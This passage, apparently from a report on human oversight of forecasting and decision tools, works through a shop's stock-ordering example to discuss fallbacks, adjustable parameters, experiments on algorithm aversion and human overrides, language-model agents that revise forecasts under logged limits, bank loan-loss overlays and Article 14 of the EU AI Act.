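**Practice without the tool.** Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. The shop's manager could write down a forecast each week before opening the order screen. This takes a few minutes and requires no extra stock, and after a year the manager would know how accurate their own forecasts are. But it mainly provides practice for ordinary weeks, and the Air France crew lacked training for the unusual situation. To practice for unusual weeks, the manager could also work through old sales data to which someone has added a sudden jump.

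The monitor can warn the manager before it starts the fallback. If the shop's cumulative-sum test triggers the fallback at a score of 5, the monitor could display a notice at 3. After the competitor closes, the notice would usually appear in the first week and the fallback would start in the second, giving the manager time to look for a cause. In stable times, a false notice would appear about once a year.

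The screen should show which method produced the order, when that method took over and why. It should also state the next step, because the Air France copilots recognized the change of mode but did not follow the procedure. In the shop, the message could read: "Simple forecast in use since Monday. Demand was unusually high for two weeks. Check for local changes before approving."

If the ordering software fails, the manager needs the supplier's phone number, an up-to-date stock list and permission to order manually. If the list exists only in that software, a crash will disable both the main tool and the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes this weakness in the original Simplex design.

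The manual method also needs enough people. The buyer described earlier has two hours for 300 products and, at five minutes per order, can work out 24 by hand. A company that relies on manual control would have to choose those 24 in advance, probably the products for which a mistake costs most, and prepare a simple forecast or a fixed order for the other 276.

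## Parameters that users can see and change

Working out 24 orders by hand and leaving the other 276 to a cruder method is excessive when only one number in the tool is out of date. The shop's software orders too little because it still uses 100 units as average demand. Everything else, from the stock count to the safety margin, still works. If the manager could change the 100 to 140, the software would propose a suitable order on the first Monday after the closure.

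An adjustable parameter is an assumption, weight, limit or input that a tool's user can see and change. It lets the user correct the tool without doing all of its work. It also gives the user a new way to make mistakes, some of which last longer than a single bad order.

### Where a user can intervene

The shop's manager could intervene at five points between the data and the order.

| What the manager changes | Example | Effect on later weeks | Effect on other products |
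|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Add 30 units that the stock count missed | Later counts start from the right figure | None |
| An assumption | Raise average demand from 100 to 140 | Changes every later forecast and order | Only if they share the assumption |
| An objective or limit | Raise the maximum order from 120 to 160 | Affects every later order above 120 | Affects all products under the same limit |
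| The model | Forecast from last week's demand | Changes every later forecast | Affects all products that use the same model setting |
| The final number | Order 147 units instead of 107 | None | None |

A change works best when it is made to the parameter that is wrong. Suppose the manager sees that the order is too small and tries to enlarge it by raising the cost of a missing unit. To get an order of 147 from a forecast of 100, the manager would have to raise that cost from £3 to more than £600,000. This would correct the order, but the software would keep adding 47 units to the forecast even after somebody had corrected the forecast to 140.

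Choosing another model requires the least knowledge. The manager can switch to last week's demand plus a safety margin without estimating the new average, and the shop's costs then come to about £18 a week. Earlier research reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) suggests that people who can choose the model and its settings are more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always find the best.

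### One changed assumption or many changed orders

Raising the assumed level works even if the manager's estimate is rough. If the manager guesses 130 instead of 140, the software orders 137 units and the average cost falls from £100 a week to £20, compared with £13 for the best order.

Typing 147 over the proposed order works just as well in the first week, but the following Monday the screen shows 107 again. If the manager is away or forgets one week in five, the average cost is about £30 a week. The forecast is still 100, so anyone who uses it to plan deliveries or staff will plan for too few customers. The monitor will also keep raising alarms about an error the manager already knows about.

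The difference is greater with several products. Suppose the shop sells 20 products, each with the same demand and costs as the first. After the competitor closes, demand for 15 of them rises to 140 and demand for the other five stays at 100. If nobody changes anything, the 20 products cost the shop about £1,560 a week. Raising a shared demand assumption by 40% takes one edit and reduces this to about £420. Raising it only for the 15 products whose demand rose would reduce the cost to about £250, but the manager would have to know which ones they were.

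A mistake in a shared assumption also affects every product that uses it. If the competitor had closed for only a day and demand for all 20 products was still 100, the same edit would raise the weekly cost from about £250 to £930. Wrongly overriding one order would have cost the shop a single loss of about £34.

A user's adjustment can also become wrong as the tool learns. Suppose the software uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2, and the manager sets it to add 40 units to every forecast. After ten weeks the software's own forecast has risen to about 136, so the total is 176. The shop orders 182 units, and about 42 are left over each week. Feddersen calls this double counting, which means correcting for something the model already includes. A control that sets the current level to 140 avoids the problem because the software then updates from 140 instead of adding 40 to each new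 forecast.

### Control and acceptance

The algorithm aversion described earlier is weaker when people have some control over the forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well school students had done in a standardized test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and they knew the model was far from perfect.

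When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could move each prediction by up to ten percentile points, 76% chose it. Among those who could change only ten of the 20 predictions, but by any amount, 73% chose it. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the model whether they could move its predictions by ten points, five or only two, compared with 47% of those who could not change them. People apparently wanted some influence over the result but did not need much.

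Participants who could modify the model's predictions were also more accurate, because more of them used the model, which predicted better than they did. In a third experiment, people who could modify the predictions were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model for later predictions.

The same effect could do harm after conditions change. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 20 units on average and the tool's by 17, and ignore any adjustments people make. If making the tool adjustable raises the share of people who use it from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 19.0 to 17.7 units. If the tool's error then grows to 30 units and people keep using it at the same rates, the average error is 27.6 units with the adjustable tool and 23.2 with the non-adjustable one.

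### Free editing with a bad algorithm

In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) tested what people do when they can freely edit a bad forecast. They asked 288 students at Osaka University to look at a year of a share's prices and forecast its price 30 days later. Some learned that their algorithm's average error was 4.9%, and others that theirs was 18.4%. The students made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final one.

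Some students first made ten practice forecasts, then saw either only their own results or the algorithm's as well. The table shows the weight of advice, the 0-to-1 measure described earlier, when students could edit freely.

| Practice | Accurate algorithm | Inaccurate algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Practice, own results shown | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Practice, both sets of results shown | 0.48 | 0.17 |

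Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway towards the algorithm's, whether the algorithm was good or bad. They knew its accuracy but not their own, so they had little to compare an error of 18.4% with. After practice, they knew their own average error was about 8%, and they relied on the bad algorithm much less. Even so, Tse and colleagues found that the bad algorithm made the students' final forecasts worse than their first ones.

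It can make sense to give a bad forecast some weight. If two forecasts have independent errors and neither is usually too high or too low, the best weight on the tool is

(own error)² / ((own error)² + (tool's error)²).

With errors of 8% and 18.4%, the formula gives a weight of 64 / (64 + 339), or about 0.16, almost exactly the weight that students gave after practice. Since their forecasts still got worse, the formula's assumptions probably did not hold, or students followed the algorithm on the wrong shares. After a level shift, the assumptions certainly fail because the tool's errors all go in the same direction. If the shop's manager expects 140 units, the tool forecasts 100 and the manager settles on 120, the shop still loses about £41 a week.

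The experiment does not show that the freedom to edit caused the over-reliance. In another task, the same students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. When the algorithm was bad, they relied on it about as much as when they could edit, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The two tasks used different price charts, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that an edit button gives little protection if people don't know how good their own forecasts are. The weekly record of the manager's own forecasts, suggested earlier as practice for a fallback, would provide this information.

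Limits that allow only small edits have a different weakness. Being able to make small edits was enough to make people accept the model in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, and the limits also reduce the damage from bad judgement. If the shop's manager could change an order by no more than ten units, the worst edit in stable times would cost about £7 a week. After the competitor closes, however, the manager could order at most 117 units, which would still cost the shop £70 a week. The manager might feel in control but be unable to correct the error. Such a limit needs an exception for lasting changes, or it should restrict edits to the final number but not to the assumed level.

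### Forecasts split into level, season and events

Many forecasts are a sum of parts, and a tool can show each part separately. Feddersen gives an example from a test with Walmart food sales. For Memorial Day, a public holiday in the United States, the general level of sales was 72 units. The model subtracted 28.4 because sales were low at that time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday:

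72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1 = 70.2 units.

A manager who knows the shop will be shut on the holiday can see which part of the forecast is wrong. If the manager saw only the total of 70, it would be hard to tell whether the model had included the holiday.

Feddersen tested three versions of a forecasting screen with 230 people recruited online, most of whom worked in management or sales or hoped to. The first version showed only the forecast. The second also showed the forecast's parts, and the third let people change those parts. In all three, people could drag individual forecast values up or down. Each participant reviewed two-week forecasts for three products and earned a bonus for making them more accurate.

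In the table, an error of 1 means the final forecasts were as accurate as the model's, and a higher error means they were less accurate.

| Screen | Share of forecasts changed | Average error relative to the model | Spread of that error (standard deviation) | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Parts visible | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Parts visible and adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

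Neither seeing nor changing the parts significantly reduced the average forecast error. People who could change the parts edited fewer forecasts, but some of their edits were extreme. Four of the five largest changes in the study came from this group, and almost all of those were changes to parts. Moving the Monday effect alters every Monday in the forecast, so a careless mouse movement there does more damage than one that changes a single day.

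Control did not increase trust here either. People who were given adjustable parts were less satisfied than those who saw only the forecast, and they rated their understanding of the model lower than both other groups did. Feddersen suggests that the extra controls made people aware of what they did not understand. If so, their lower confidence was more realistic than that of the people who saw no explanation, who rated their understanding highest.

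Feddersen acknowledges that this was a hard test for human judgement. Participants knew nothing about the products that the model didn't, so most changes were bound to make the forecasts worse, but the bonus encouraged them to make changes anyway. A manager who has seen a competitor close is much better placed to adjust a forecast. An early version of the experiment included a change in conditions, in which Monday sales rose by 30% and Tuesday sales fell by 20% in the last 16 weeks. Participants would have known that something had happened on those days and had to correct for it. Feddersen dropped this because people in a trial run found the task overwhelming. Still, participants clearly improved the forecast for one product where the model's forecast was visibly too low, which suggests that people can spot a serious error.

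Earlier research on separate parts is more encouraging. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (Feddersen and Cleophas, 2024) describes GRAFFECT, a 1990 program that guided students in identifying first the trend and then the seasonal pattern. Their forecasts were significantly better than those made without this structure, and about as good as those of the best statistical methods. In two case studies from 2010, forecasters had to classify what they knew about coming events as, for example, a passing disturbance, a lasting jump or a change in trend. This made their adjusted forecasts more accurate than both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecasts alone.

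These results are compatible with Feddersen's. GRAFFECT helped people who had to make a forecast themselves, and the case studies involved experts with real information about events, whereas Feddersen's participants started with a good forecast and had nothing to add to it. Separating a forecast into parts therefore seems to help people apply knowledge they have, but it does not replace that knowledge. Feddersen and Cleophas have since built a neural network that adds up separate effects for weekdays, promotions and holidays, so that a manager can correct just one. Its forecasts of retail sales were competitive with those of less transparent models, but they did not test whether managers make good corrections with it.

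### Language models that revise a forecast

A language model can make such corrections itself, and software can restrict what it may change. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel company Trip.com in which a forecasting model, TimesFM, produces a baseline forecast and an agent revises it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use other programs. This one looks up holidays, past sales and other information, and changes the forecast where it finds a reason to.

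The agent works on a table with past sales, the baseline forecast and a copy of the baseline that it may edit. It can change the copy only in a few ways, such as multiplying the values over a range of dates or replacing the values on chosen days. The software rejects changes to past sales or the baseline. Every accepted change goes into a log with its dates, reason, evidence and a confidence score.

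Liao and colleagues tested the system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The baseline did not predict the fall in sales during the Spring Festival in February 2026, so the agent replaced the baseline with figures based on the same holiday a year earlier. This reduced the average percentage error over the holiday from 263% to 33%. Prophet, a statistical model given the holiday dates, had an error of 156%. In a longer, 126-day test, the agent's forecasts were the most accurate in all four holiday periods, but its average error in tickets over the whole test was slightly larger than Prophet's.

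This demonstration is promising, but it uses little data and concerns an event that recurs every year. A competitor's closure has no counterpart in last year's sales. The agent is also instructed to rank what a user tells it last as evidence, after past results and historical patterns. A change based only on a user's instruction gets a confidence score of 0.3, compared with 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree. This weighting is sensible for holidays, but after a closure the manager's information may be the only evidence. Liao and colleagues did not test the system with users, and they leave user approval of important changes for future work.

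### Conversations and plans

Users also need a good way to examine a tool's data and settings before they change anything. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and tables. The researchers gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks of increasing difficulty, with the same factory data in the chatbot and the dashboard.

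| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding, but as the tasks got harder this benefit shrank and its advantage in accuracy disappeared. Figliè and colleagues suggest combining the two, because complex decisions require people to compare several figures at once, and a conversation shows them one after another. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a newer one might do better on the hardest task. Neither version let people change anything, so the study does not show which is better for adjusting a forecast. Still, a manager who asks a chatbot to "allow for the closure" should be able to see, on a screen that stays in view, that average demand has gone from 100 to 140 and nothing else has changed.

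A language-model agent can also write a plan and then carry it out, so users can intervene at either stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with such an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in the execution where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily led people to misjudge how far they could trust the agent.

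In the shop example, a plausible plan is weak evidence that the order will be right. An agent might propose to check the stock, forecast demand, calculate the order and send it to the supplier. These steps are all sensible, so the manager would have no reason to edit them. The error appears only when the agent carries out the plan and forecasts demand of 100. If the agent paused before sending the order, the manager would have a specific number to question, which approving the plan alone would not provide.

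Being able to question an agent may not be enough either. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) draws on several experiments and warns that explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead them to rely on a system too much. Interfaces that let people ask for explanations in conversation can have the same effect. A tool that fluently answers every question about its forecast may therefore discourage the manager from checking the forecast against conditions on the street outside.

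### Designing the controls

Features meant to improve reliance don't always do so. In their review of experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that such features made reliance more appropriate in seven, made it less appropriate in five, and had no explicit effect in six. The requirements below are therefore reasonable inferences from the evidence and the shop's arithmetic, and designers should test them with the people who will use the tool.

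Parameters should have names and units that users already know. In Feddersen's trial run, the word "trend" confused people because they expected the line to rise or fall, and it was usually flat. The final version called the line the "general level of sales". The shop's software could show "average weekly demand: 100 units". Most managers would struggle to interpret a smoothing weight of 0.2, but they can judge a setting described as "after a lasting change, the forecast makes up about two-thirds of the difference in five weeks".

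Before a change takes effect, the screen should preview its consequences. A preview of the forecast alone is probably not enough, since Feddersen's screen redrew the forecast after every change and people still made extreme ones. A more useful preview would show the effect on the decision, including what happens if the user is wrong:

"This week's order will rise from 107 to 147 units, and later orders will rise too. If average demand is now 140, you will save about £87 a week. If it is still 100, you will lose about £34 a week."

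With these figures, the manager can see that the change is worth making if there is more than about a 28% chance that demand has really risen to 140. This assumes that demand is either 100 or 140, but it is a better basis for a decision than a line on a chart.

The tool should also ask users why they are making a change and save their answer. Feddersen cites a 2000 study in which people who had to request a change explicitly or give a reason made fewer harmful changes but kept making beneficial ones. However, requiring a long explanation for every order can discourage good corrections, as the example of the busy buyer showed. Adjustable assumptions reduce this burden because a single sentence, such as "competitor closed permanently on Saturday", can cover every affected product for as long as the change lasts. The tool should also record the dates, the evidence and how confident the person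 is, as Liao and colleagues' log does.

Each change needs an expiry date, because people forget temporary settings. If another competitor opens and demand returns to 100, an assumed level of 140 will cost the shop an extra £34 a week until somebody notices. When the date arrives, the tool should show recent demand and prompt the manager to renew, revise or remove the change. It should not restore the old value automatically, because if demand is still 140, going back to 100 would cost £87 a week more than keeping the change. Until the manager responds, the safer setting is the one that fits recent demand better.

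Finally, users need to be able to undo one change without losing the others. Feddersen's adjustable screen had a separate reset button for each part of the forecast, and Liao and colleagues' system always keeps the baseline. With the baseline preserved, the shop can later compare both forecasts with actual demand to check whether the manager's change helped. Because undoing a setting does not recall an order that the supplier has already delivered, the screen should also show the deadline for cancelling.

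## When human overrides improve results, and who may make them

A control that lets someone raise average demand from 100 to 140 units is useful only if they have a good reason to raise it. An override helps when the person has relevant information that the tool lacks and gives it roughly the right weight. Many overrides in real companies fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### How large a correction can be

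Let e be the error the tool would make (the outcome minus the forecast) and a the person's adjustment. The squared error changes from e² to (e − a)², so the gain is

e² − (e − a)² = a × (2e − a).

This is positive if the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. Over many forecasts, the average gain is

2 × average of (a × e) − average of a².

The first term is the value of the person's information. It is positive only if they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and reduce those that are too high. The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustments. If a shop manager moves the forecast ten units up or down on a hunch in a stable period, the first term is zero and the second applies in full, so the typical error rises from 10 units to about 14.

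A manager who knows about a change can still make a harmful override. Suppose the competitor that closed was only a small kiosk, so average demand rises from 100 to 110 units. The manager knows about the closure but has to guess its effect.

| Rise the manager assumes | Order | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (no override) | 107 | £20 |
| 10 units (correct) | 117 | £13 |
| 20 units | 127 | £18 |
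| 40 units | 147 | £37 |

The override saves money if the assumed rise is below about 23 units. With an assumed rise of 40 units, the manager is right about the closure and the direction of the change, but the shop loses £17 a week more than if the manager had done nothing.

### Forecast adjustments in four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software produced a statistical forecast, which staff could change after discussing promotions, prices, the weather and other news. The working paper behind the article, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results. The table separates upward from downward adjustments. Its first two columns of figures show the share that moved the forecast in the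 right direction, for adjustments smaller and larger than the median.

| Adjustments | Smaller ones in the right direction | Larger ones in the right direction | Average percentage error before | Average percentage error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 41% | 29% |

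Larger adjustments were in the right direction more often than smaller ones, probably because staff made them only when they had reliable information. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, a difference the researchers attribute to optimism about sales.

The manufacturers' upward adjustments raised the average error but lowered the median error from 20% to 18%, so a minority of very bad adjustments caused the rise. About a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, a third were in the right direction but too large, and a third were in the right direction but too small. Those that were too small typically reduced the error by 15 percentage points, while those that were too large left it almost unchanged. This is consistent with the formula, since an adjustment that is in the right direction but too small always reduces the error.

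*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains why the retailer's upward adjustments look disastrous. Staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much customers would buy, so their "forecasts" included a safety margin. The same confusion would cost the shop money, because if the manager entered the sensible order of 107 units as the forecast, the planning software would add its own margin and order 113 or 114.

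Neither a ban on small adjustments nor a ban on upward ones is a good general rule, though these results might suggest both. When Fildes and colleagues tested removing the smaller half of adjustments on later data, the manufacturers' average error rose from 43% to 45% for upward adjustments and from 30% to 36% for downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments would have made the manufacturers' forecasts much more accurate, but they consider such a ban unrealistic for most companies. In the shop, it would block the correction that the closure requires.

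People also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to private information. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer and found that users made larger adjustments to forecasts from AI than to those from older statistical models. In their laboratory experiments, the type of algorithm had no direct effect on the size of adjustments, but in both settings users reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

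### When buyers know more than the algorithm

A field experiment at an American car-parts retailer shows how much the value of overrides can vary within one company (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). An algorithm recommended which slow-selling products the shops should stop stocking, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. The retailer then followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

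Following the overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers could ask their supplier contacts how a part was selling. Dealers usually handle repairs while a car is under warranty, so suppliers see the demand for a new part before an independent retailer does.

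A company with such results can allow overrides for some products and forbid them for others. If new products bring in a tenth of profits when the shops follow the algorithm, allowing overrides only for new products would raise total profit by about 2.3%, while allowing them for all products would reduce it by 5.77%.

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, appear to have found the opposite. They studied a consumer-goods company that supplied one of China's largest online retailers. Each of 1,888 products was randomly assigned to one of three groups for 50 weeks. Forecasts for the first group were fully automatic. Human forecasters could intervene at two of the six forecasting steps for the second group and at all six for the third. The researchers compared the groups' forecast errors in the last week, separating products launched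 within the previous six months from established ones.

| Human involvement | New products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Two of six steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| All six steps | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Full human involvement gave the worst results for new products and the best for established products 13 weeks ahead. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most when uncertainty is low and the horizon is long. The paper doesn't make clear whether a perfect score on the 13-week measure is 0 or 1, but these rankings hold either way. The figures for new products are imprecise because the group with full involvement probably included only about 70 of them.

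The finding does not contradict the case for overriding a forecast after a known change, because "high uncertainty" in the study means only that a product is new. Someone looking at a few weeks of sales for a new shampoo has no more data than the algorithm and may see patterns in random variation. But the shop's manager knows a specific fact that explains why the forecast is too low. The shop's product has been on sale for years, so its uncertainty would be low by the study's definition.

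The same distinction helps explain why the car-parts buyers did well with new products. They had information from suppliers, and they were deciding whether to keep a product, which is easier than estimating its sales in a particular week. It is therefore better to allow overrides when people can name the fact that the tool is missing than to allow them whenever a product is new.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

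Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county introduced a program that uses public records to estimate each child's risk and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to compare recalculated scores with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

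For the highest-risk cases, the program displayed a label calling for an investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated in that range.

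Staff could do this because they still had the information from the call and access to the county's records, which contained the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have never worked without a score, might not do as well.

The study is encouraging, but it concerns a tool with faulty inputs rather than a change in conditions. Many of the errors were small, and the recalculated score is only an estimate of risk. If the relation between family circumstances and risk had changed instead, the records would have been accurate, and no one could have found the problem by checking them.

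Two randomized trials of similar tools also left decisions with staff. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) found that hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when staff had an algorithm's support. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that giving supervisors in Northampton County a risk score led to more services for the children at highest risk and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they are evidence for the tools. Testing whether the overrides improved on the tools' recommendations would require a group in which staff had to follow the score.

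None of these field studies compares overrides before and after a major shock. Revilla and colleagues measured a week in April 2020, during the pandemic, but one week of data is not enough to tell whether human involvement had become more or less useful. The case for overriding a tool after a shift is therefore partly inferred from people's success when they had information the tool lacked.

### Ways to use what people know

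The simplest arrangement lets people change any output. At the online retailer Zalando, for example, algorithms set the prices of most products and managers can override those prices, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe. But people often change the output by a similar amount whether or not they know anything useful.

Participants in experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) predicted demand with help from an algorithm and sometimes had information it lacked. They tended to settle on a fixed compromise between their own forecast and the algorithm's, which *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls naive advice weighting. Suppose the shop's manager always goes halfway. In an ordinary week, the manager guesses 90 and the tool forecasts 100, so the compromise of 95 is five units too low. After the large competitor closes, the manager expects 140 and the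 tool still forecasts 100, so the compromise of 120 is 20 units too low. The manager should have used the tool's forecast in the ordinary week and their own after the closure.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people did better when they knew which information the algorithm used, and better still when they based their changes only on information it didn't use. The manager would then start from the tool's 100 units and estimate only the effect of the closure, which helps prevent double counting.

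**Putting the information into the tool.** A company can record the closure as an input and let the software work out the orders. This suits a fact that affects many products, as with the adjustable assumptions described earlier. George Mason University suggests a similar division of work for the car-parts retailer, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm distributing them among the shops. But a tool with no record of earlier closures cannot estimate the effect of this one, so somebody still has to supply the figure of 40 units.

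**Correcting the human adjustments.** Software can also estimate how much weight to give a person's changes. Fildes and colleagues tested a simple rule that applies half of each adjustment and a statistical model that estimates the best weights from earlier forecasts. The table shows the average percentage errors on later data that was not used to fit the model.

| Forecast | Manufacturers, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, upward | Retailer, downward |
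|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast alone | 32% | 53% | 30% | 35% |
| With the full adjustment | 43% | 30% | 48% | 24% |
| With half the adjustment | 38% | 49% | 39% | 28% |
| With learned weights | 33% | 29% | 27% | 19% |

The half-adjustment rule reduces the damage from optimism but also weakens good corrections. The learned weights work better because they treat upward and downward changes separately, but they depend on people keeping their past habits. If the manager's earlier increases were usually too large, the model will shrink the first increase that is fully justified. Fildes and colleagues also warn that forecasters may put in less effort, or exaggerate their figures, if they know software will correct them.

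In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses set prices, then showed salespeople the price their own model would set. Such a model applies a person's usual policy more consistently than the person does, but after conditions change, it repeats decisions that suited the old market.

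*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. On average, the procedure was correct 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

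The method works by making better use of correct AI answers. When correct AI advice contradicted people's own view, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such disagreements. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

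This makes the procedure risky after a shift. If both people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person must also be right. With h at 70% and m at 80%, the procedure is right 83% of the time. If a change in conditions reduces the AI's accuracy to 50%, the procedure is right 70% of the time, the same as one person working alone. If the AI's accuracy falls to 30%, the procedure is right 62% of the time, so using the AI makes the decisions worse than one person's alone.

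Disagreements would also rise in this example, from 38% of cases to 50% and then 58%. A company could use that rise as a warning before it knew any outcomes. But the procedure is designed for choices between two answers, so for a weekly order the company would have to define how far apart two forecasts must be to count as a disagreement.

### Who has the authority

The person who knows about a change may not be allowed to act on it. The shop's manager can see that the competitor has closed, but head office may control the forecast settings. An organisation can require approval for some overrides and leave others to staff. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only when staff wanted to leave one of the highest-risk cases uninvestigated, where a mistake could be most serious. For the shop, a sensible rule might let the manager change one week's order immediately but require head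 office to confirm a lasting change that affects many shops.

Switching off a whole tool usually requires broader authority, as when the hospital committee decided to stop the sepsis alerts. But approval must be quick, because each week of delay after the large competitor closes costs the shop about £87.

Banks had to settle such questions for their credit-loss models during the pandemic. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, which applies in much of the world outside the United States, a bank must set money aside for loans that it expects borrowers not to repay. A basic version of the calculation is

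expected loss = probability of default × share lost after a default × amount lent.

If a bank has £1 billion of loans, a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss after default, its expected loss is £8 million. If unemployment then jumps, a model fitted to data from earlier recessions might raise the probability of default to 6%, and the expected loss to £24 million. If the bank's staff think that government wage support will keep defaults to 4%, they can reduce the figure to £16 million by hand. Accountants call this a post-model adjustment or overlay.

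The pandemic gave banks reasons to adjust their models' forecasts up or down. Wage support and payment holidays weakened the usual link between a falling economy and unpaid loans, so a model could predict too many defaults. Payment holidays also kept borrowers in serious difficulty from being recorded as late, so a model that relied on missed payments could predict too few. In March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, told companies not to apply their existing methods mechanically and to consider adjustments where models could not reflect the pandemic.

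These overrides were clearly justified, but they also gave banks a chance to manipulate their results. A smaller expected loss increases reported profit, so the managers who know the loans best may benefit from a low estimate. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority addresses this in *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate required capital. It expects them to follow a consistent process for adjustments, document their reasons, review adjustments in proportion to the sums involved, and plan how to fix the weakness in the model. A 2024 European Central Bank report on these adjustments favours linking them to specific risks over adding one general reserve.

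The principle is also useful outside banking. A shop that has to raise the same forecast by hand every week for a year should fix the forecast. Nobody whose bonus depends on a large override should review it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not ordinary software for ordering stock. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

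- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

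These rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

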